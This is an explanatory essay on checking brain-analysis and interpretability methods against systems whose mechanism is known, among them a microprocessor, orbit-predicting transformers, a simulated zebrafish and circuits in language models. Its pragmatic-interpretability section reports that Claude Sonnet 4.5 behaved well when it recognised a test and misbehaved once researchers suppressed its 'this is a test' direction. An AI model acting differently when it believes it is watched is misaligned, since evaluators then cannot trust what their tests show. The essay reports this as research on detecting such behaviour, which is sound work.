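Researchers cannot check a model of the brain against the correct explanation, because no one knows it. They can only compare models with one another, and even the best may work quite differently from the brain. Some researchers therefore apply the same methods to a system whose mechanism they already know because someone designed or programmed it. They can then check whether an explanation of how it works is correct. A method that fails this test deserves less trust when applied to a brain, though one that passes may still fail there.

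### A microprocessor treated as a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, analysed the 6502, an early chip used in the Apple I computer. Atari's games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, recorded every transistor, and treated the games as three behaviours of an animal.

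Engineers understand this chip at every level. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adding circuit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard methods for analysing brain data, applied to the chip, would lead researchers towards this description.

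Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can no longer do after losing it. To imitate such lesions, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Forcing on any one of 1,565 transistors stopped none of the three games. Another 1,560 stopped all three, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The chip's transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, and presumably one game needed a circuit during start-up that the others did not. The usual reasoning from lesions would wrongly conclude that some of those 186 transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

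Neuroscientists also plot tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing rate depends on a feature such as the angle of a bar. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five examples in the paper is directly involved in setting it. They probably appear tuned because both their activity and the picture change from one stage of the game to the next.

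The correlations were also misleading. The number of transistors that switched at the same moment varied in a way that independent transistors could not produce, even though most pairs among the 64 were almost uncorrelated. Researchers had found the same combination in nerve tissue and hoped to use it to learn how neurons interact. On the chip, it arises from simple connections that the statistics do not reveal.

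Granger causality, a method for tracing influence between regions, partly succeeded. It tests whether the past of signal X improves predictions of signal Y beyond what Y's own past allows. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Jonas and Kording also used dimension reduction to approximate the activity of thousands of transistors as weighted sums of six shared signals. They compared these six with 25 signals whose purpose engineers know. Two of the six followed the two phases of the clock that synchronizes the chip, and another followed whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. The method therefore found quantities that are important to the chip's operation, but it didn't show how the chip uses them, and Jonas and Kording could identify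 them only because they already had the list of known signals.

The complete wiring diagram made a perfect simulation of the chip possible, but it did not make the chip understandable. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

### Whether the chip is a fair test

Unlike transistors, neurons are noisy, have far more inputs, and often back one another up. Jonas and Kording accept this and advise caution about generalising from the chip to the brain, but argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has a single type of part, behaves identically every time, and researchers can run any experiment on it. Their argument is convincing for noise and the variety of parts, but less so for tuning curves, which they concede may be more informative in the brain if its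 areas are more specialised.

The games are also a poor choice of behaviour to study. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, so the chip only started up three programs, each of which uses many circuits at once. The lesions might have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Jonas and Kording reply that neuroscientists can rarely make an animal perform just one computation. That is true of most behaviour, but physiologists have sometimes isolated a single process, as Hodgkin and Huxley did with the voltage clamp.

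Jonas and Kording expect they would have got further by controlling the chip's program, knowing in advance to look for adders, or using methods that search for parts within parts. Their results therefore count against common methods used without a hypothesis, not against neuroscience as a whole. *A dynamical perspective* makes a similar comparison for research on gene regulation in single cells, and recommends combining recordings over time with experiments that alter genes.

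The study has two other limits. Jonas and Kording had no scoring rule and judged for themselves that the results fell short of a satisfying understanding. They also did not try to build a model that predicts the chip's behaviour, so they could not test whether accurate prediction would reveal the mechanism.

### A network trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this in the experiment on simulated orbits that Zador cites. The mechanism the network should have found is Newton's law of gravitation:

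F = G m₁m₂ / r²

F is the force between a planet and its star, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

Vafa and colleagues generated ten million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next bin. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

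To find out what the network had learned, they examined how it generalised from a few examples. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so the rule a learner picks reveals its assumptions. The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, has four steps:

1. Make 100 small training sets. Each contains 100 points from orbits, labelled with a number calculated from the planet's true state (its relative position and velocity, and the masses). Each set uses a different simple formula.
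2. Train a separate copy of the network on each set.
3. Give all the copies the same new points, and measure how similar their answers are for each pair of points.
4. Do the same with a simple model that receives the true state directly, and compare the results.

The network often gave similar answers for very different Newtonian states and different answers for similar ones. If it had organised orbits by those states, it would have treated two points as similar whenever the simple model did.

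Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to output forces. For the planets of our solar system, they gave it 1 per cent of the true forces, and it estimated the rest poorly. In a larger test with thousands of solar systems, they used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's estimates. Five samples of 1,000 points produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which includes neither the distance nor the second mass. The same search, applied to a simple model that had received the true state, found Newton's law all five times.

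The network's estimates probably follow no short formula, so the search returned whatever formula happened to fit each sample. It is less likely that the network used a different law for each sample, because Vafa and colleagues drew all five samples at random from the same test set and the estimates came from one network. The network still failed to learn Newton's law.

A planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier star, so the network could not have learned the mass from the orbit. This might also make the test seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it failed too.

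A network can predict orbits without learning the forces that produce them, but other tasks require a model of those forces. Zador writes in The Transmitter that such a network could never send a rocket to the moon. A rocket's engine adds a force that is absent from every orbit in the training data.

### Other networks, more data and shorter descriptions

The experiment on orbits tested only one type of network, but Vafa and colleagues tried four others on simpler tasks, including the board game Othello. After training on game records, all of them chose legal moves at least 99 per cent of the time, but they did poorly on the probe. When a network had to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. Its original training had required it to predict moves but not to reconstruct the whole board.

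*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to the bins used to represent positions. At the start of training, the network has no information about which bins are neighbours. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear prediction of a bin's position from the network's internal representation explained only 86 per cent of the variance in its true position. A network that represents positions this imprecisely cannot easily work out the distances it needs to calculate the force.

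More data improves the map, but slowly. In small tests on sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, the map improved much more slowly as the data approached 100 million positions. Using fewer bins helped much more than adding data. A model given exact coordinates instead of bins doesn't need the map, but small errors then build up until the predicted planet may fall into the sun. Adding noise to the earlier positions during training largely prevented this.

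Even with exact coordinates, the network did not learn Newton's law when it could use the last 100 positions. Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit from its internal activity almost perfectly, but the force less well. The network had apparently fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued it, as Kepler might have done. When they limited it to the last two positions, the force became almost perfectly readable and the ellipse less so.

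Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's laws. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. The acceleration depends on the star's mass and the planet's current position. Every star in this simplified dataset had the same mass, so the network could learn it once. If the masses varied, the network could not infer the star's mass from two positions and would need at least a third. When the mass is known, the planet's next position can be computed from its last two. Liu and colleagues also built this important fact about Newtonian mechanics into the network by choosing a context of two.

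The network that fitted ellipses predicted better than the one that computed forces, so choosing by prediction score would have meant choosing Kepler's description over Newton's. Kepler's description is correct for the simulated planets, which do move in ellipses, but it would not cover a planet that another planet pulls off course.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, conclude from the original orbit result that the main problem is that networks often fail to acquire the mechanism at all, not that they are difficult to interpret. They argue that training itself therefore has to encourage networks to find the mechanism. Liu and colleagues' work supports this, because a change in training made the force readable. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), a follow-up from November, also measures how much a predicted planet's angular momentum drifts. Angular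 momentum should stay constant under Newton's law, so this measure can expose a forecast that gets the positions nearly right but violates the physics.

Another idea is to reward short descriptions. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) describes a system that explains observations with small programs. For each possible program length, the system multiplies the error by a penalty that grows with every step, then keeps the length with the lowest result. If the penalty grows by a factor of 1.25 with each step, an extra step lowers the result only if it cuts the error by more than 20 per cent.

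But ordinary training already favours simple functions, which can lead a model to learn a shortcut instead of the true rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as minimising the combined length of a rule and the corrections needed to recover the data from it. Suppose the true rule takes 1,000 bits more to write down than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bit of corrections per example. The shortcut gives the shorter total until there are 10,000 examples. Even with unlimited data, the true rule gives the shorter total only if the data include cases that the shortcut gets wrong. Vafa and colleagues had left out the pull between planets, so ellipses described all their orbits, and a preference for short descriptions might have favoured ellipses too.

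### Recovering equations from data

Some programs search for equations directly. As King recounts, the BACON programs of Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues rediscovered scientific laws by looking for ratios and products that stay constant. One was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance D from the sun to the time P it takes to complete an orbit. With D in units of the Earth's distance and P in years, Jupiter has D = 5.20 and P = 11.86, so D³ and P² are both about 141. Mars has D = 1.524 and P = 1.881, so both are about 3.54. The ratio D³/P² is therefore about 1 for both planets.

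Researchers now call this task symbolic regression. Modern programs try many combinations of variables and operations and favour formulas that are accurate and short. Vafa and colleagues used one to extract formulas from their network's estimates.

In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the recorded motions of the sun, planets and moons. They trained a network to predict accelerations, then used symbolic regression to turn the forces it had learned into a formula. The network also had to estimate the masses, which it was not given. But Lemos and colleagues had built Newton's second and third laws into the network, so it represented motion as the result of forces between pairs of bodies. They had also assumed that physics is the same in every place and direction. Symbolic regression therefore had to find only how the force depends on mass and distance.

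This is a success, though Lemos's network had far more help than Vafa's. It also shows how much the answer depends on choosing the right variables. A formula search can find the law of gravitation when given masses and distances, but someone first has to decide that those variables matter, and for most of the brain nobody knows which variables do.

### A simulated zebrafish

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tried to recover a circuit closer to a real brain. They used a simulated zebrafish larva with a realistic body, cameras for eyes and a circuit based on experiments. When the simulated larva sees stripes drift past, it turns and swims with them, as real larvae do. The researchers know every equation in the circuit. They recorded 36 units, of which eight receive signals from the eyes, 24 combine those signals to detect patterns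 of motion, and four send commands for swimming and turning.

The fish saw four combinations of inward and outward motion in its two eyes. Three were used for fitting and ordinary testing, and the fourth was held out as a new stimulus. The task was to predict all 36 units for the next 256 time steps.

The true equations failed this test when Lueckmann and colleagues first ran them without the visual input. The equations predicted worse than a trivial model in which activity never changes, because activity in the true circuit fades without input, whereas in the recordings the moving stripes had kept it going. With the visual input added, the equations' error fell almost to zero, so anyone who had ranked the models without it would have rejected the correct one.

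Lueckmann and colleagues then used a large language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to search for models. It wrote each model as a short program, which another program trained and scored on data from the three familiar stimuli. The language model then revised promising programs, and the search continued for up to 500 versions. In a second search, it also received hints about the circuit's wiring, including the order of the three groups and a table showing which of the first eight units send input to each of the 24 motion-detecting units. The table did not show how strong the connections were or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory.

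The best model from each search had these average errors, with activity measured on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure the wiring error, Lueckmann and colleagues slightly changed each unit's activity, recorded the effect on all the others, and compared the result with the true circuit.

| | Search without hints | Search with wiring hints |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
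| Prediction error, new stimulus | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Wiring error | 8.33 | 0.26 |

On familiar stimuli, both models were nearly perfect. On the new stimulus, the model found without hints had an error about 2,800 times as large. Its motion-detecting units depended mainly on their own past activity, whereas those in the true circuit respond to the current signals from the first group. The instructions for the search included a warning that the test would use unfamiliar patterns and a request for the underlying causal rules, but the search was scored only on familiar stimuli.

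The prediction score on familiar stimuli therefore did not reveal that the mechanism was wrong, and it could even rank worse models higher. Among the 50 highest-scoring models from the search without hints, the median error on the new stimulus was 0.008. The top scorer's error was about 17 times the median.

The new stimulus was a better test, but it could still miss wrong wiring. An error of 0.008 is less than 1 per cent of the full range, and someone without the true equations might have accepted it. But the median wiring error of those 50 models was 7.58, almost as bad as the top scorer's. Researchers could detect the wrong wiring by intervening on one unit at a time. In a real fish, they would stimulate or silence neurons and check whether the model predicts the effect.

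The search found the right mechanism because of the wiring hints. They revealed a lot, including that the motion-detecting units do not depend on their own past activity. The search still had to find whether each connection excites or inhibits and how strong it is relative to the others, and it got both largely right. This is encouraging for researchers who have a connectome.

The simulation was also easier to model than a real brain. Lueckmann and colleagues could record every unit without noise and knew the exact input to the circuit. They plan to release the connectome of a real zebrafish whose brain activity has already been recorded, which will allow a harder test. Since nobody knows the true equations governing that fish's brain activity, researchers will have to test the models with new stimuli and interventions.

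## Reverse-engineering trained neural networks

A trained artificial neural network is as open to inspection as the simulated zebrafish. Researchers can record every unit, change any weight and rerun the network on the same input. Yet according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the company's developers do not know how its Claude models perform most of their tasks.

A copy of a network's weights, used as a model of that network, predicts every output on any input and after any change to a weight. It also meets both conditions of Kaplan and Craver's 3M requirement, because each number in it stands for a real part of the network and each calculation for a real influence of one part on another. Empiricists and mechanists would both have to judge it a perfect model, but, as with the simulated microprocessor, nobody understands the copy any better than the original.

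Mechanists can answer that a complete description is only a starting point, and that someone still has to pick out the relevant details. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes their aim as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand.

### Features, circuits and interventions

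Many single units, the obvious parts to start with, respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that networks represent more concepts than they have units, by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many units. Researchers call such a pattern, or direction, a feature.

A layer with two units can represent three concepts, A, B and C, with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. The first unit has the same activity for B and C, so we can't tell them apart from its activity alone. Instead, for each pattern, we can multiply each unit's activity by the corresponding number in the pattern, add the products and replace a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the totals for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0. If A and B occur together, their totals are only 0.5 each, so the scheme works best when the concepts rarely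 occur together.

A sparse autoencoder searches for such patterns automatically. It is a network with one hidden layer, usually much larger than the layer under study, which learns to reproduce that layer's activity x. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where x̂ is the reconstruction, the f's are the activities of the hidden units, which cannot be negative, and λ sets the penalty on activity. Because of the penalty, only a few hidden units are active for any one input. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each hidden unit most strongly and give it a label, such as "Texas". The results vary, however. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders can disagree about individual features while agreeing about the larger space of activity that the features occupy.

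The next step is to trace a circuit, a group of connected features or units that together perform a task. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, compares this to how biologists take a mechanism apart and work out what each piece does. In one of Rabiza's examples, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI found that, in a network for recognising photographs, units that respond to striped patches feed units that respond to lines, which feed units that detect curves. They then wrote this algorithm into a new network from scratch, which Lillicrap and Kording had proposed as the test of a real account of how a network works.

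A circuit found by looking at activity is only a hypothesis. Hu and colleagues point out that a network can contain information it never uses. Language models, for example, can represent grammatical properties that their task doesn't require. Researchers therefore intervene, for example by ablating a feature (removing its activity) or patching it (replacing its activity with what it would have been for another input). If the output changes as the hypothesis predicts, the feature probably matters.

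The change that follows an ablation does not reveal what the ablated feature does, and it can mislead. When researchers ablate part of a language model, later parts sometimes compensate, so the ablated part looks less important than it is. An intervention can also exaggerate a part's importance. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered their song. The sudden silencing had apparently disturbed other regions that could function without this one.

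### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) applied all of these steps to one small transformer. The network had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 50 and 80, the sum is 130 and the answer is 17. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on new pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

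The network had learned to place the numbers on circles. On each circle, the step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a turn, where k is a whole number. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding 113 to a number makes k complete turns and returns to the same point, so a circle suits addition modulo 113.

The algorithm has four steps:

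1. The network's first layer converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle layers combine these into the coordinates of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights hold the fixed numbers cos(wc) and sin(wc), which the network uses to compute a score:

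   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. The network adds up the scores from several circles with different values of k and picks the answer with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here that happens only if a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

One circle would be enough in principle, but the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. The network used five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the first circle, 17, the right answer to 50 + 80, scores 1, and the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn make almost one full turn. On the second circle, 25 lies nearly opposite 17. If all five circles count equally, 17 gets a total of 5, 25 gets 1.4, and no wrong answer gets more than 2.6.

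The first clue was that activity throughout the network rose and fell periodically as a and b increased. Nanda and colleagues broke the first layer's weights down into waves and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had substantial weight. Later layers used five of these six. They also found ten directions in the hidden layer's activity, two for each of the five frequencies, that account for nearly all of the output weights. For each direction, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in activity.

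A good fit could still leave out something the network depends on, so the interventions are better evidence. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while removing everything except those frequencies reduced it by 70 per cent. Without the ten directions, the network did worse than if it had assigned every answer the same probability. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas in sines and cosines. This raised the error, which was already tiny, by only 3 per cent and did not change accuracy.

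The algorithm also helps to explain the grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would have done at different points in training with only the five frequencies, and how well without them. The circular algorithm began to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400. Accuracy on new pairs barely improved for thousands of passes and jumped only after the algorithm was in place, as the training penalty on large weights removed the answers the network had memorised. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines how such frequencies emerge from random starting weights.

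Someone who knows this algorithm can say a good deal about the network without running it, as de Regt and Dieks require. For example, if only the circle with k = 14 were left, the most likely mistakes would be answers eight too high or eight too low. But Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to reach this understanding of a network that does one kind of sum.

### The clock and the pizza

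In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that similar networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, which moves information between positions in the input and can also multiply quantities. In others, they held the attention constant, which made multiplication difficult. Both kinds of network learned to give the right answer every time.

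Zhong and colleagues call Nanda's algorithm the Clock because it adds angles the way a moving hour hand does. The alternative, the Pizza, takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4. Their midpoints all lie on the line through the centre and 2, although the midpoint between 10 and 6 is on the far side of the centre. The network therefore only has to determine which line through the centre the midpoint lies on. It can treat the two sides alike by taking absolute values, which is easier for it than multiplying.

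The Pizza has a weakness. The numbers 11 and 5 also add up to 4, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet. The two algorithms therefore give different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The network got 33 per cent of the sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

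Accuracy on held-out sums cannot distinguish the two algorithms, since both are always right. Removing one of a network's frequencies would not distinguish them either, because it would make both less accurate. Zhong and colleagues therefore needed tests whose results would differ between the two. They also found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as they gradually changed the attention from constant to ordinary. Only about a third of their one-layer networks, and fewer of the deeper ones, placed the numbers on circles. They left the other solutions for later study.

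Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that there are two algorithms. They grouped the hidden units by frequency and examined the combined input to each group. The points for all the possible sums should lie on the rim of a circle if the network is a Clock, and fill the whole disc if it is a Pizza. The researchers found discs even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a Clock, and hundreds of further networks of both types looked much alike. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

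In an earlier paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, the same researchers (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposed that all these networks share a more abstract algorithm. They argue that each group of units narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on that group's circle, and that only the right answer is in every group's set. Remainders can identify a number in a similar way. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be any of several numbers, but if it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

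Whether two networks run the same algorithm depends partly on how abstractly one describes them, just as two programs with different code can sort a list in the same way. But whether the points lie on a rim or fill a disc is a question of fact. The outputs of Zhong's two networks depended to very different degrees on the distance between a and b, so the networks must differ somewhere. Nearly three years after the first analysis, researchers who could inspect every weight still disagreed about how such networks add.

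### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations of one network would pass the usual tests. They chose a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

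They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate. Suppose a unit's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The unit can be read as OR if any activity above 0.2 counts as "on", or as AND if the threshold is 0.7. Each unit's interpretation had to be consistent with those of the connected units, but this still left an average of 536 possible interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

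Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR, for example, can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", which have different intermediate steps. To test whether the network follows one of these algorithms, researchers change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change to the units that supposedly represent it, and check that the algorithm and the network give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found that both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to map them onto the network.

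Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. When several neuron models fit the same recording, a new experiment can often distinguish between them. Here the researchers already had the whole network, so the ambiguity comes from tests that accept too many circuits.

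Some of these explanations conflict less than they seem to. Several circuits can each be sufficient to compute XOR, so finding one does not show that the others are unused. The OR and AND labels do conflict, but the unit in the example just counts its inputs, and both labels hide this by describing a graded quantity as a logic gate.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. A pragmatist can accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people to control it. Someone who wants a single explanation can require more of it, such as accounting for every unit and justifying any omissions. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

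Another reply is that XOR is too easy. It has only four possible inputs, so very different algorithms can agree on all of them, whereas an account of Nanda's network has to fit 12,769 inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to four gates. This fits Cao and Yamins's expectation that harder tasks leave fewer solutions. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

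### Tracing the steps of a language model

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model the company had released the previous October. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes their method. They trained a substitute for the model's hidden layers, built from up to 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output. The resulting graph can have millions of connections, so they kept only the most important ones.

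Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly added "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between the two cities or worked out the state first. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", alongside a more direct route from Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the model itself and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

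They also studied rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, features for words that could end it, such as "rabbit", were already active. Suppressing them at that point changed the last word, but suppressing them later had no effect. This is good evidence that the model prepared the rhyme in advance, although it is trained to predict one word at a time. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

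Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The published examples are successes the researchers selected, so they show that the model can work in these ways but not how often it does.

The substitute is also far from a perfect copy. In a test on a smaller model, the substitute's most likely next word matched the original's about half the time, on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. To study a single prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the substitute match the original exactly, but nobody can interpret these corrections. The method also takes as given where the model's attention moves information, so it cannot explain why the information moves there.

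### Full understanding or useful tools

Nanda now leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which announced in late 2025 that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it was disappointed by the field's progress. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activity with considerable errors, and most methods work poorly on models that reason at length or act as agents. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarizes Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

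The team wants researchers to choose a practical task and start with the simplest method that might work. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first showed no misbehaviour. The model had become good at recognising tests, and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers used the difference in the model's activity between two contrasting prompts as a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They knew little about how the model recognised tests, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the subtraction.

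The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it was wrong to judge them by how accurately they reconstruct activity. Contrary to the team's expectations, most classifiers built on the autoencoders' features did not cope better with unfamiliar data. The autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had come to favor probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, which he called "really boring" but effective. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he also argued for work that researchers can check on today's models.

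Lindsey and colleagues instead think the best way to judge a method is by qualitative investigations, as people judge a microscope by the discoveries it makes possible. The DeepMind team worries that researchers can easily fool themselves this way, and the many explanations of the XOR network support that worry. But the team's preferred test is compatible with understanding, since a researcher can use an explanation to predict the result of an intervention and then check the prediction.

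The pragmatic approach is less convincing when a practical result depends on an explanation. The 8 per cent figure is informative only if the subtraction stopped the model from recognising tests without otherwise making it behave worse. The DeepMind team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Ruling them out requires knowing more about what the direction does, though not a complete account of the model.

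Full reverse-engineering may also be impossible in general. The Transmitter's *Trading places* cites proofs that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of units. Silencing every combination of the 512 hidden units in Nanda's network would take about 10¹⁵⁴ experiments. Nanda and colleagues needed very few because they had noticed the periodic pattern and knew what to test. The proofs therefore rule out a method that always works, but they don't rule out success with a network that has a recognisable structure. Nobody knows how much of a large language model has such a structure.

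### From networks back to brains

Hu and colleagues think that interpretability researchers are repeating the history of neuroscience. Neuroscientists first studied single cells that respond to a bar or a face, then patterns across many cells, and later how those patterns change over time. Researchers studying vision networks also began with units that respond to recognisable objects, then found that such a unit may matter little to the network's performance. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat the choice of what to describe, whether units, features or larger patterns, as a hypothesis they might have to revise.

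They also distinguish each part's role from the way the parts depend on one another. In one of their examples, mice had to remember for a short time which movement to make, while the activity of neurons on both sides of the brain predicted it. When Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced the neurons on one side, their activity soon returned to the right pattern, but it did not recover in time when the researchers silenced both sides. Each side can apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Someone who had silenced only one side might have concluded that the mouse stored its plan elsewhere.

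Neuroscientists can also use interpretability directly, by analyzing a network trained on scientific data to learn how the data might have been produced. Hu and colleagues stress that the result is at first only a hypothesis, because the network may predict the data through a different mechanism from the one that produced them. This was partly true of the digital twin of the mouse visual cortex.

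In 2019 Hidenori Tanaka, Surya Ganguli and colleagues had more success with networks trained to predict the responses of retinal cells to natural scenes. For several artificial stimuli, they calculated which of a network's internal units contributed most to the response, and reduced the network to a much simpler model. Most of the mechanisms they found agreed with earlier experiments. One new mechanism concerned the burst of activity that some retinal cells produce at about the time the next flash is due when a regular series of flashes stops. Because the simplified model has only a few pathways, physiologists can look for matching cells in a real retina and test whether silencing them stops the response.
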